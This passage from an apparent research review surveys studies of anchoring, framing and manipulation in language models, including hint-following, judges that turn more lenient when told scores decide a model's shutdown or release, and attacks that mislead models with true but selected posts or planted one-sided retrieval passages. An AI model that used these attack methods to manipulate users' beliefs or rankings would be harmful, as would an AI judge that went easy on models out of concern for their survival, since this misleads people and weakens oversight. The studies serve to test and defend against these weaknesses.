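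The professor's hint had the strongest effect, but the friend's and the dog's had nearly identical effects. The dog's hint shifted the log-odds by an average of at least 2 in Qwen and Gemma, which multiplies the odds by more than 7. SmolLM3's reasoning included the line, "So the user is probably not an expert, but their dog is." The questions on which the dog's hint moved a model were largely the same ones on which the friend's did, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89. An attacker could therefore test one kind of hint to learn which questions are vulnerable to another.

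Jhang's results suggest that larger models are better at telling sources apart. In 32 everyday decision problems, Jhang marked one of two options as the status quo or the default and told the model that the option had been picked at random. In other versions, an independent adviser who had looked at the person's circumstances recommended the option. The advice moved the stated probabilities by at least 5 percentage points in all six configurations tested, whereas the random labels had several small average effects.

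### Separating anchoring from sensible use of a number

To work out how much of a shift the evidence justified, researchers can tell the model exactly how reliable the source is.

Guo and colleagues did this with Qwen and Gemma. They described a predictor that is right with probability *r* and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. The predictor names option B with probability *r* if B is correct and (1 − *r*)/3 if another option is correct, so the likelihood ratio is 3*r*/(1 − *r*). The ratio is 1 when *r* is 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, and below 1 when *r* is lower.

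Both models moved *towards* the suggested option when the predictor was no better than chance, and even when its stated accuracy was zero, which should have led them to rule the option out. Raising the stated accuracy *r* from 5% to 95% should multiply the odds by about 360, but it multiplied them by only 4.3 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. Both models did move away from an option when a professor said it was *not* the answer, so they could follow a negative hint when it was explicit.

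Another test replaced the professor with a malicious actor trying to mislead the model. The average shift was still positive, at about 0.44, which would take a 20% answer to 28%. In some of the written reasoning, the models treated the suggestion as an instruction, so part of the shift may come from obedience rather than misplaced trust.

One objection is that the share of runs in which a model gives an answer is not the same as its degree of belief in that answer. A model that always picks the most likely option could change its answers a lot in response to a small, justified change of belief, so the sizes of these shifts are hard to judge. But this doesn't justify the models' shifts at 25% accuracy, where the right change of belief is zero. A stronger objection is that all three models in the study have only a few billion parameters, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether much larger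 ones behave the same way.

Other designs give partial answers. Jhang compared a random source with a reliable one, which shows whether a model distinguishes the two, but only if the model can't already answer the questions. Asking about invented quantities meets that condition, but the prompt must also make clear that the number is random. Owusu and colleagues replaced the irrelevant number with a string of Xs of the same length, which rules out the possibility that any extra sentence would have had the same effect.

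Smaller choices in experimental design can also affect the result. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) combined nine models with different personas, anchor distances, ways of presenting the anchor, questions and rules for outliers to produce 2,430 versions of one anchoring experiment. These versions illustrate how such choices can lead researchers to different conclusions, so a single anchoring index for "language models" means little without those details.

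### Where the effect arises inside a model

A language model processes its input through a series of layers, and researchers can copy internal activity from one run into another to see which parts of the model contribute to an effect. Huang and colleagues used this method to trace anchoring mainly to the early layers.

Owusu and colleagues looked more closely at four models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, each with seven or eight billion parameters. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice form and put a slot-machine number, the anchor, in front of each. They then ran the questions without the anchor, but overwrote most of the model's internal activity with activity from the anchored run. If the model still favoured the right answer over the anchor as strongly as it normally did without one, the parts they had not overwritten must carry the anchor's effect.

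Connections between components explained the effect better than whole components did. On a scale where 1 means that even a small selection recovers the full difference, selected connections scored between 0.92 and 0.97 and selected components between 0.60 and 0.71. Some advantage was to be expected, because connections are finer-grained. Low and high anchors used nearly the same pathways within a model, but the location of those pathways differed between model families. Llama's began mostly in the earlier layers and Qwen's in the middle and later ones, so Huang's finding about early layers is not a general rule. The instruction-tuned versions, which have extra training to follow users' requests, used broadly the same layers as the originals but different key connections. These results make it unlikely that a developer could eliminate anchoring by removing one part.

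Training may help explain why models favour suggested answers. Suppose a developer gives a model a reward *R* for choosing the suggested option and penalises it, with weight β, for drifting from its earlier behaviour. In theory, the model does best by adding *R*/β to that option's log-odds, whatever the question and whoever suggested it. Guo and colleagues trained a small artificial model this way, with *R* = 1 and β = 0.6, and it began to follow a source that carried no information. They couldn't check whether the same had happened to Qwen, Gemma or SmolLM3, because they had no access to the intermediate stages of those models' training.

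## How far does wording move the verdict when the facts stay the same?

In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened to kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme, although its outcome and the odds for the second were the same in both versions.

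Because a frame doesn't change the facts, a researcher can write two versions of one case and compare the answers. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) does this for advice about health, money, careers and consumer rights. It uses a template that fixes the decision, the possible benefit and the possible harm, and varies only how the probability is described. For example, a treatment might be described as having a 90% chance of working or a 10% chance of failing.

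Comparing a model's verdicts on two wordings of the same case can mislead if the rewriting accidentally changes a fact, or if the model would change its answer after any rewording, slanted or not. Single examples can also mislead. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), one logically equivalent change to a prompt raised the share of responses choosing a particular option from 4.3% to 68.8%, but that result doesn't show how often shifts that large occur.

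### Dilemmas retold to favour the other option

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, tested framing on 24,070 cases with two options each. Their benchmark, FRAGILE, covers moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between roles, such as a duty at work and a duty to a friend. They recorded which option a model chose, then used other language models to rewrite the case in favour of the option it had rejected. They did this in three ways:

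- Value-tinted narration retells the scenario so that a value supporting the rejected option, such as security or tradition, seems central.
- Temporal framing describes the rejected option by its short-term effects and the chosen one by its long-term effects.
- Vivid narration turns the rejected option into an action scene, so that "censor the post" becomes "hit censor, stopping it from spreading".

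Hwang, Kim and colleagues report an average flip rate of 28.6% across all decisions, whether or not the original choice was good. By model, the rates were 28.6% for Llama-3.1-8B, 21.9% for Mistral-7B and 32.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, which average 27.6% rather than 28.6%. The researchers also measured how often a neutral paraphrase changed the decision, and this control makes the framing effect look smaller. The figures below are averages over the three models.

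| Kind of frame | Flip rate with the frame | Flip rate with a neutral paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Value-tinted narration | 41% | 20% |
| Temporal framing | 30% | 20% |
| Vivid narration | 13% | 15% |

Vividness changed verdicts no more than ordinary rewording did. The other two frames had an effect of their own, but much of the headline flip rate reflects models whose verdicts change easily. Many of the paraphrase flips were close calls, however. In Mistral and Qwen, flips that shifted at least 15 percentage points of probability from one option to the other were about twice as common with value-tinted narration as with paraphrases.

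The conference abstract *FRAGILE* reports that the flips consistently follow the frame's intended direction. The design guarantees this, because there are only two options and the frame always favours the rejected one. Even flips that any rewording would have caused therefore go in the frame's direction. The gap between the table's two columns is better evidence that the frames steer decisions.

The rewritten texts also probably didn't preserve all the facts. An AI grader scored how well each one did so on a scale from 1 to 5. Temporal and vivid versions averaged about 4.9, but value-tinted ones, which had the largest effect, averaged 4.4. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate", which leaves out that the ideology is harmful.

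Temporal framing had its strongest effect in medical triage, where it flipped 55% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model. Triage is about urgency, though, so a judge has some reason to prefer an option whose effects come "right now" over one whose effects come "months from now", even if the rewriter meant only to shift the emphasis.

The three models are small and had to answer with a single token, without reasoning first. Hwang, Kim and colleagues report similar patterns in larger and closed models.

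### Questions that name an answer

The user's question can also frame the case. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, September 2026) built questions around 756 cases from law, medicine, finance and household robotics. Experts set the right answers, and the researchers varied how the question pointed towards a right or wrong one. In one case, a person wants to sue a national chain whose local shop has closed, and asks which office to name in the claim. The right legal category is "courts", and a tempting wrong one is "consumer".

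Bias can enter at three levels. At the root level, the question itself names a category, such as "consumer". At the propositional level, the question stays neutral but comes with a premise that points towards a category, such as the person's dissatisfaction with the shop. The global level combines a premise with a question that names the answer. Yes-or-no questions blur these levels, because they have to name an answer, so the multiple-choice results are easier to interpret. Averaged over nine open models, accuracy was:

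| Level | Pointing to the right answer | Pointing to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Root (the question names it) | 80% | 44% |
| Propositional (a premise suggests it) | 80% | 74% |
| Global (both) | 82% | 47% |

With a neutral question and no premise, the models scored between 55% and 62%. Naming an answer in the question therefore affected scores a lot, and adding a premise to a question that already named one changed them little. The 74% is puzzling because a premise chosen to mislead should not produce a higher score than a neutral question. Perhaps the premises also helped the models interpret the case by pointing out details of it.

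The models behind these averages differed widely. At the root level, Mistral 7B scored 88% when the question named the right answer and 28% when it named a wrong one, while Llama 3.1 70B scored 67% and 61%. The effect was weaker for robot instructions, where GPT-4.1 mini completed 58% of the task when the wording leaned the right way at the root level and 53% when it leaned the wrong way.

Kim and colleagues also report a strict score, which credits a case only if the model answers every version of the question correctly. In the yes-or-no format, all nine models scored 0%. That is less serious than it sounds, because each case came in about sixty versions and the models' ordinary accuracy was only 52% to 61%, not far above chance. The multiple-choice scores, from 1.4% to 35.2%, better show how fragile the correct answers were. All the text models answered without reasoning first, so the study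 doesn't show how much reasoning would help.

### Why a judge can say yes to opposite questions

The operator of an AI judge must choose how to word its question, and that wording applies to every item the judge sees. *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, January 2026) asked 14 models pairs of opposite questions about the same text, such as whether it is toxic and whether it is non-toxic, with each question in a separate prompt. A consistent judge answers yes to one and no to the other.

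One way to get two yeses is a general inclination to agree. Suppose a judge's evidence puts the log-odds that a comment is toxic at *x*, and its inclination adds *b* to the log-odds of any "yes". Then:

log-odds of "yes" to "is this toxic?" = *x* + *b*

log-odds of "yes" to "is this non-toxic?" = −*x* + *b*

Both are positive when *x* lies between −*b* and *b*. If *b* is 0.5, the judge says yes to both questions about any comment that is 38% to 62% likely to be toxic on its evidence. A judge with a negative *b* says no to both. Clear cases don't produce contradictions in either direction, so the contradictions should occur mainly in borderline texts.

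Every judge contradicted itself on some texts. These are the shares of pairs with contradictory answers for five of them:

| Judge | Truthfulness | Jailbreak detection | Toxicity | Grammar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 6% | 7% | 3% | 7% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 6% | 11% | 2% | 5% | 6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 5% | 3% | 7% | 8% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 18% | 13% | 71% | 4% | 26% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 59% | 80% | 34% | 92% | 66% |

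The Llama models leaned towards yes and OpenAI's models towards no, but only by about 2 percentage points at most, so a general leaning can't explain all of the inconsistency. Qwen 2.5 14B contradicted itself on 71% of the toxicity pairs but only 4% of the grammar pairs, which looks more like trouble with one negated prompt than a habit of answering yes or no. Answers also varied by task. Models tended to answer yes to questions about toxicity and grammar, and no to questions about truthfulness and jailbreaks.

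A 6% contradiction rate is small for a single chat, but if the rate carried over, an operator using GPT-5 to check a million answers for jailbreaks would get conflicting verdicts on roughly 107,000 of them. An operator who ran only one version of the question would not see these conflicts.

### Telling a judge what its verdict will cause

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) kept the text and the question the same and changed what they told the judges about the consequences of the scores. They asked three judges to label each of 1,520 AI responses, ranging from clearly safe to overtly harmful, as safe or unsafe. In one condition, they didn't mention consequences. In the other three, they told the judges that low scores would get a model retrained, that low scores would get it permanently shut down, or that high scores would get it released to millions of users.

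The judges mostly became more lenient. The largest shift on the safety benchmarks came from a 32-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which judged borderline responses to harmful requests from HarmBench. It labelled 33.1% of the responses unsafe in the neutral condition and 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to release, a drop of 9.8 percentage points.

The typical effect was much smaller. Gupta and colleagues report average shifts of 2.2 to 3.5 points, depending on judge and condition, but averaging their detailed results for the two safety benchmarks gives only 0.3 to 2.6. The direction of the shift also depended heavily on the benchmark. On HarmBench, verdicts were more lenient than in the neutral condition in 30 of 36 comparisons. On WildGuard, which uses adversarial prompts collected from real users, they were more lenient in only 16 of 36 and stricter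 in 13.

A more lenient verdict can be more accurate. Qwen2.5-72B wrongly labelled 10% of the clearly safe HarmBench responses unsafe in the neutral condition and 7.3% in each of the other conditions.

There is also a case for letting consequences affect a yes-or-no verdict, even though they are no evidence about the response. If *p* is the probability that a response is unsafe, a judge that wants to avoid costly errors should call it unsafe when:

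*p* × cost of missing an unsafe response > (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm

The threat of a permanent shutdown makes a false alarm more damaging, so some leniency would be reasonable. Release to millions of users makes it more damaging to miss a harmful response, so the judge should become stricter. On HarmBench, the judges generally became more lenient in the release condition, which the greater potential damage doesn't justify. But DeepSeek-R1 became stricter in that condition for all four kinds of WildGuard response. There is therefore evidence of bias, but it is inconsistent, and a general tendency towards leniency doesn't explain all of it.

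Gupta and colleagues also searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for signs that it had considered the consequences, and found none in 4,560 judgments. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning would not expose the bias. But they searched by keyword, and common words on their list, such as "consequence" and "production", would probably appear by chance a few times in thousands of discussions of harmful content, so the complete lack of matches may mean that the search itself failed.

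### Product rankings and investment scores

Wording has its largest effect on a commercial decision in product comparisons. People often ask a model which supplement or appliance to buy, and the model reads comparison articles on the web before it answers. *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* (Alhamoud) presents FramingBench, a benchmark that rewrites such articles without changing the products' specifications. It covers 19 influence techniques from communication and advertising research, 10 consumer domains and 7 models, including GPT-5.4 and a Claude Sonnet model. The rewriting changed all seven models' rankings, and the strongest technique put a chosen product first in 76% of cases.

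The 76% figure is for the best of 19 techniques, so a typical one is weaker. The size of the effect also depends on how often the chosen products would have come first anyway. If an article compares five equally good products, each would come first 20% of the time by chance, and 76% would be a very large effect. The effect would be much smaller if the chosen products were already strong favourites. Still, a seller needs only one technique that works, so the maximum matters more to them than the average. *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* also reports that standard defences against prompt injection did little to help.

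Sellers can also write their own descriptions. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), superlatives in a software tool's description strongly increased some models' preference for the tool but did not affect a Claude model's.

In finance, the same figure can often be described favorably or unfavorably. The CFA Institute's *Managing LLM Bias in Investing* (2026), a September report from the professional body for investment analysts, tested nine OpenAI models on 10 investment scenarios, with 900 prompts per model. The prompts presented the same data either positively or negatively. In an example from EconoTimes' *CFA Study Finds Prompt Framing Alters Some AI Investment Scores* (2026), a firm had either kept 77% of its clients or lost 23%.

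Framing had its strongest and most consistent effects on assessments of client retention and drawdown (an investment's fall from its peak). Its effects were weaker or less consistent in the other scenarios, which included credit defaults, concentration risk, stress tests and portfolio performance. So a firm can't assume that a model that judges one kind of figure consistently will do the same with another. The study tested one company's models on hypothetical cases and measured their evaluations, not real investment results.

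### When the choice of words is evidence

One objection to all these experiments is that people choose their words for a reason, so their wording can itself be evidence. Suppose an independent inspector writes "3% of workers had a serious accident" in 60% of reports on unsafe firms and 20% of reports on safe ones, and otherwise writes "97% had none". The two statements are equivalent, but the inspector is three times as likely to choose the negative version for an unsafe firm as for a safe one. If a supplier always picks the flattering version, its choice of wording provides no such evidence.

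In *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) tested phrases that convey urgency or rank. They gave five open models two conflicting but harmless instructions and put such a phrase before one of the instructions, which made the models more likely to follow it. They argue that this "is not necessarily a flaw", since people respond to the same cues. That seems right for instructions, because urgency is a good reason to do one task before another, but urgency is not evidence for a judgment such as whether a supplier is safe.

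The objection is strongest against FramingQA. A person who asks "is this a consumer question?" often has some reason to suspect that it is, and a model that gets only 55% to 62% of the neutral questions right could reasonably treat the wording as evidence. The models weren't told that the wording in this benchmark was uninformative. Root-level questions named each of the three wrong options as often as the right one, so a named answer was correct a quarter of the time, the same as a random guess. FRAGILE has the same weakness, and some of its frames may also have changed the facts.

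The paired questions give a better answer to the objection, because an operator who asks the same question about every text reveals nothing about any particular one. A judge that didn't know this could still take "is this toxic?" as a sign of suspicion and "is this non-toxic?" as a sign of approval, and say yes to both. But that reasoning wouldn't lead it to say no to both, as OpenAI's models tended to do. The stakes experiment also avoids the objection, since a model's future release has no bearing on whether a response already written is harmful.

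FramingBench and the CFA Institute study fall in between. An enthusiastic review is some evidence of quality if the reviewer is independent, and an analyst who writes "lost 23%" may know that this is a lot for the industry. In the CFA Institute study, putting both the positive and the negative description in the prompt reduced the framing effect more than any other remedy tested. The models could have been responding to the slant or to information implied by the wording, because including both descriptions removes both. A cleaner test would keep a single description and tell the model that a coin toss had chosen it, much as Jhang told models that a default option had been picked at random, so that any remaining shift could not be a sensible response to the writer's choice.

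## Can a model be misled by statements that are all true?

Psychologists call it paltering when someone creates a false impression with true statements. A supplier can do this in at least three ways. It can choose which facts to include, as in the file that left out the third plant. It can arrange facts so that a reader infers a link between them. If it mentions a new safety programme just before a year without accidents, the programme seems to have worked, even if the good year came first. Or it can publish so many pages about its record that a search for the firm returns little else.

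The three-passes example showed how much selection alone can distort a judgment. Experiments on language models have mostly combined selection with arrangement or crowding.

### A rumour made from true posts

*Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, January 2026) introduced an attack that uses only true social media posts to make a model believe a rumour. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, November 2026) reported nearly the same main results and added experiments on why the attack works. Both papers come mainly from the University of Liverpool.

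The team used a collection of 4,950 factual Twitter posts and 1,090 false or unverified rumours about six events: the Charlie Hebdo attack, the Sydney café siege, the Ferguson protests, the Ottawa shooting, the Germanwings crash and Vladimir Putin's disappearance from public view. For each rumour, one model chose facts and wrote a suggestive account, and a second cut the account into short posts and ordered them. A third checked every statement against the original posts and gave feedback for revisions. The new posts could not present the rumour as fact, and the team excluded source posts that stated it.

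The model under test played the role of an analyst. It read the finished posts without seeing the rumour, then gave its own conclusion and its confidence in it. The team then showed it the rumour and asked whether the posts supported it. They ran each test five times.

One rumour was that Ahmed Merabet, a police officer, was the first person to die in the Charlie Hebdo attack, but the attackers had already killed people inside the building. The analyst read seven posts, which placed Merabet outside the building, described a confrontation, mentioned the hashtag #JeSuisAhmed and reported his death. No post gave the order of the deaths. The analyst inferred that Merabet was an early victim because he appeared early in the story. It reported a confidence of 0.92, and it accepted the rumour in all five runs.

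The posts give a reader some reason to suspect that Merabet died early, but not much. Twelve people died in the attack, so if each was equally likely to have died first, the odds that Merabet did would be 1 to 11. Even on the generous assumption that posts like these were five times as probable if he died first as if he didn't, the odds would rise only to 5 to 11, a probability of about 31%.

In the Sydney example, the posts gave a count of 13 people alongside reports about hostages, and the analyst concluded there were 13 hostages.

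Twelve of the 14 models accepted the rumours in more than 65% of runs:

| Family | Share of runs in which each model accepted the rumour |
|---|---|
| GPT | 4.1-nano 85.5%, 4o-mini 83.1%, 4o 77.4%, 4.1-mini 72.7%, 4.1 65.9% |
| Claude | 3 Haiku 91.5%, 3.5 Haiku 76.7%, 4.5 Haiku 42.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3B 55.4%, 7B 67.1%, 14B 71.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small distilled versions) | 1.5B 71.6%, 7B 79.2%, 14B 76.8% |

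Each newer Claude Haiku accepted fewer rumours than the one before. Larger GPT-4.1 models also accepted fewer than smaller ones, but larger Qwen models accepted more. The most resistant model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, was also the newest, released in October 2025, so these rates are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

The acceptance rates also appear to be based on far fewer than 1,090 rumours. The collection has 126 rumours about Putin's disappearance, which at five runs each would mean 630 runs per model. Yet for 10 of the 14 models, the acceptance rate for that event is a whole multiple of 1/30, which is what six rumours at five runs each would produce. The rates for the other events show the same pattern. Together they suggest a total of about 158 rumours, the number Hu and colleagues used in a later part of the study after removing duplicates. That is enough to show that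 acceptance was common, but the rates for the smaller events are rough.

Accepting a rumour wasn't always a clear mistake either, because the models had to say whether the posts *supported* it, and evidence can support a claim without establishing it. Some rumours also went only slightly beyond the posts. For example, one rumour was that the Ottawa gunman was a convert to Islam, and the posts for it mentioned reports of a conversion.

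Still, the posts caused most of the acceptance. In a separate test, Hu and colleagues asked three models about 158 rumours, with and without the posts. Qwen2.5-7B called the rumours true in 57% of cases with the posts and 6% when it relied on its general knowledge. The figures were 60% and 6% for Qwen3-8B, and 89% and 20% for Llama-3.1-8B. Replacing the real names in the posts with invented ones barely changed the answers, so the models weren't just recognising famous events.

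The models were often confident as well. In 56 of the 84 pairings of model and event, the model accepted the rumour and had a confidence of 0.8 or more in at least half of all runs. However, this was confidence in the analyst's first conclusion, which was not necessarily the rumour.

### How much of the effect comes from the order?

Hu and colleagues tested the attack on the Charlie Hebdo rumours, removing parts of it in turn. The full procedure led to acceptance in 77.0% of runs. The rate fell to 69.7% without the step that ordered the posts, and to 63.5% without the checker's requests for revision. When they used a single prompt for all the choosing, writing and ordering, the rate was 26.8%.

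The ordering step therefore accounted for only about 7 points of the effect. The simpler versions also used fewer model calls, so part of the 50-point gap between the full procedure and the single prompt may come from the extra calls rather than the division of roles. Either way, a casual selection of true facts misled the models much less often than a carefully revised one. This is only somewhat reassuring, because models did the revising too, and the checker usually gave its first approval after about three rounds.

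More posts didn't always help the attack. GPT-4.1-mini was most likely to accept a rumour after reading 11 to 15 posts, and less likely after 16 to 20. Hu and colleagues suggest in *Lying with Truths* that longer sequences add noise and contradictions, but the sequences differed in content as well as length.

They also conclude that stronger reasoning makes models more vulnerable, but the evidence for this is weak. In the November figures, asking two small models to reason step by step raised acceptance from 67.8% to 70.9% in one and from 74.9% to 81.7% in the other. With so few rumours, differences of that size could be due to chance. The GPT-4.1 models also show the opposite trend, with the most capable one accepting the fewest rumours.

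### Why a second opinion didn't help much

Hu and colleagues tested whether combining several analyses would catch such errors. A majority vote of the five analyst runs for each rumour still accepted 59.6% to 75.0% of the rumours, depending on the model family. A separate AI judge, given the original posts and all five analysts' reports, accepted 57.7% to 69.5%.

Voting corrects errors when the voters make different ones. Here all five analysts had read the same posts, so their agreement added no evidence. The judge could have checked the posts for the missing link, but it was one of the small DeepSeek models, which had accepted 76.8% of the rumours when it was the analyst. A stronger judge might do better, but the experiment doesn't show by how much.

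### Valid evidence produces the same pattern

If a misleading set of posts left a trace in a model's responses, a developer could watch for it. Hu and colleagues looked for such a trace by measuring each post's pull, which is the change in the model's log-odds that the rumour is true when it sees that post alone instead of no posts.

The posts with the strongest pull did affect the models' verdicts. The team took 223 sets of posts that had already fooled another model and removed the post with the strongest pull from each. This overturned a "true" verdict in 15.5% of the sets, averaged over six models, compared with 4.8% when they removed another post at random. However, adding the same posts to ordinary coverage of the event changed the log-odds by only 0.08 on average, which was not clearly different from zero, so much of their influence depended on the other posts in the set.

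The pulls also varied more within the misleading sets than within ordinary coverage. To find out whether this variation was a sign of deception, the team built artificial worlds in which a program could check which conclusions followed from the posts. For example, if one post says that event A came before B and another says that B came before C, then A came before C. Without the second post, the conclusion doesn't follow, however suggestive the other posts are. The team then used the same writing procedure to produce some narratives whose posts established the claim and others whose posts didn't.

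The team set an alarm at a level of variation that only 10% of plain, short statements exceeded. In the three models tested, 73% to 100% of the misleading narratives exceeded it, but so did 81% to 100% of the narratives with valid evidence. The models correctly accepted the valid claims at least 96% of the time.

Decisive evidence and a misleading hint both change the model's verdict a lot, so they can look the same from its responses. To tell them apart, someone has to check whether the posts establish the conclusion.

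### Crowding out the other side

Many models answer questions by searching a collection of documents and reading the few passages that best match the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Someone who can't change the model or the search engine may still be able to publish pages that end up in the collection. Wu and Saxena study an attack of this kind, which they call epistemic bias injection. The attacker writes accurate but one-sided passages that match the question closely, so that they displace other passages in the search results.

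In one example, a user asks whether the HPV vaccine is safe for adolescents. The ordinary answer describes an established safety record from trials and millions of doses. The slanted answer says the vaccine is generally considered safe but has raised concerns among some experts, then lists possible side effects. A reader could find a source for each part of the slanted answer and still get a distorted idea of the evidence.

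Measuring such a shift requires a number for how far a text leans to one side. Wu and Saxena calculate a polarisation score in three steps:

1. Take several passages that answer the same question from different viewpoints, and convert each one into an embedding. This is a long list of numbers that a language model produces, such that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. Find the direction in which these embeddings differ most. Statisticians call it the first principal component. Since all the passages share a topic, the largest difference between them should be their stance.
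3. Project any new text onto that direction, which gives a single number:

score(*d*) = **u** · E(*d*)

Here E(*d*) is the embedding of text *d*, and **u** is the direction from step 2, scaled to length 1. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Four passages have the embeddings (0.8, 0.1), (0.4, 0.2), (−0.4, 0.2) and (−0.8, 0.1). They differ mainly in the first number, so **u** is (1, 0), and a new passage at (0.6, 0.5) scores 0.6. The bias an attack causes is the score of the model's answer with the planted passages minus the score of its answer without them.

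To check the score, Wu and Saxena had GPT-5.2 rate 350 passages on 50 questions, on a scale from strongly opposed to strongly in favour. The ranking by score agreed closely with GPT-5.2's, with an average correlation of 0.91 (1 would be perfect agreement). But someone has to read a passage from one end of the scale to find out which end is "in favour". If the passages in step 1 differed more in style than in stance, the score would measure style. The bias measures only how far the attack moved the answer from where it would have been, because a score of zero isn't a neutral or correct position.

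The main experiment used 452 controversial questions and a collection of 4,662 Wikipedia pages. The search returned five passages per question. After Wu and Saxena added one, five or ten slanted passages for each question, the search missed between 15% and 98% of the relevant ordinary passages it had previously found. At the upper end, almost all the passages the model read supported the attacker's side.

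Without an attack, an answer's score was close to the average score of the passages it drew on. Planted passages shifted the answers toward their own slant, and adding more of them increased the shift. The effect was similar in Llama 3 8B, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and GPT-4.1, despite instructions in the prompt to think critically and form their own conclusions.

The attack worked less well on narrower questions. For the controversial questions, 86% to 88% of the planted passages leaned the intended way and matched the question better than any ordinary passage. For the narrower questions, which came from a Reddit collection, only 44% to 50% did. It is hard to write a passage that is accurate but one-sided when a question has only about one right answer.

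The models may not have reasoned badly. If a collection were evenly split and the search picked five passages at random, all five would favour a given side only 3% of the time. So if the passages were a random sample, a model that found all five in favour would be right to conclude that opinion leans that way. The error is treating search results as a random sample when anyone can write a page to match the question. The model can't see how the passages got there, so a remedy fits more naturally in the search system. Wu and Saxena propose one called BiasDef, which filters passages using the same score.

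An earlier attack, Topic-FlipRAG (2025), slanted documents already in the collection. As Wu and Saxena describe it, the attacker used a language model to add a stance to an existing document through small changes of wording, then made the document more likely to appear in searches on the topic. The altered documents contained no overt falsehoods and got past several kinds of filter. In experiments with users, the resulting answers significantly affected their opinions. But the attacker needed permission to edit the collection and enough knowledge of the subject to guide the changes, whereas bias injection only requires publishing new pages.

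### What checking each sentence can catch

Wu and Saxena ran their passages through WikiCheck, a tool that compares one sentence at a time with Wikipedia. It couldn't judge about 70% of the sentences, in planted and ordinary passages alike, because it found too little information. Of the remaining sentences, it rated 73% to 79% as supported in the planted passages and 63% in the ordinary ones. A filter based on these results would have removed honest passages before slanted ones.

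WikiCheck's limits affect this comparison. The tool refuted more than a third of the checkable sentences in ordinary passages, even though the main collection consisted of Wikipedia pages. Some sentences look false out of context, and the tool also makes mistakes. Its results therefore can't establish that the planted passages were entirely accurate. A language model wrote those passages under instructions to stick to the facts, and WikiCheck refuted 21% to 27% of their checkable sentences.

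Sentence-level checks are still useful because they make invented figures and forged quotations harder to use. They matter most on topics with a strong factual consensus. Wu and Saxena expect their attack to work poorly on such topics, since an attacker who must stay accurate will find little material for the weaker side.

But such a check has nothing to examine when the model is misled by a missing accident figure, the order of two posts or the number of pages on each side. Checking the model's conclusion would catch some of these cases. For example, a reliable chronology of the attack would refute "Merabet was the first victim", but often no one has established one while news is breaking. Checking the conclusion wouldn't help the purchasing manager, because no reference work lists the supplier's risk as low or high. Another option is to check whether the evidence establishes the conclusion,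 as Hu and colleagues try to do with a tool called Grounded Monitor.

### Judges that see both sides and still pick one

The Liverpool analysts had to answer "true" or "false", so some of them may have accepted rumours because they had no better option. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested AI judges that could label a claim as supported, refuted, lacking enough evidence, or subject to conflicting evidence. The main test used 150 claims that a fact-checking dataset labels as conflicting. Each judge received the evidence that the dataset's annotators had collected, which included both sides and which no attacker had altered.

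Xu calls it "cherry-pick override" when a judge still labels such a claim supported or refuted. The first version of the instructions strongly discouraged this. It included guidance on when to use the "conflicting" label, three worked examples and a direction not to reduce a mixed case to "refuted". In the second version, Xu replaced all this with a few words explaining each label.

| Judge | Picked a side, detailed instructions | Picked a side, brief labels |
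|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 64% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 63% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21% | 59% |

A panel of three older models, which decided by majority vote, wrongly picked a side in 18.7% of cases under the detailed instructions. In almost half of these errors, two judges outvoted a third that had declined to pick a side.

Two of the judges often recognised the conflict when asked about it directly. In a fresh conversation, Xu asked each judge whether the evidence contained material on both sides and required a quotation for each side. GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had picked a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. For claims that they had correctly called supported or refuted, they reported a conflict only 8% and 12% of the time. The other two judges often failed to recognise a conflict even in cases they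 had themselves labelled as conflicting, so the test is weak evidence about them. Even the first two may have missed the conflict when they gave their verdicts and recognised it later only because the question drew their attention to it.

Listing the evidence on each side before deciding partly helped three of the four judges. GPT-5.6 Terra's error rate fell from 29% to 18%, but in two thirds of the remaining errors, it picked a side after writing down evidence for the other one. Its rate of wrongly calling one-sided evidence "conflicting" also rose from 9% to 20%.

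Judges also avoid the cautious label when evidence is insufficient, as well as when it conflicts. When the right label was "not enough evidence", the four judges still picked a side in 9% to 29% of cases. On a second dataset, which pairs supporting and refuting sentences artificially, three of the four did so more often with insufficient evidence than with conflicting evidence. Searching for more documents may help a judge that lacks evidence, but not one that already has both sides and ignores one.

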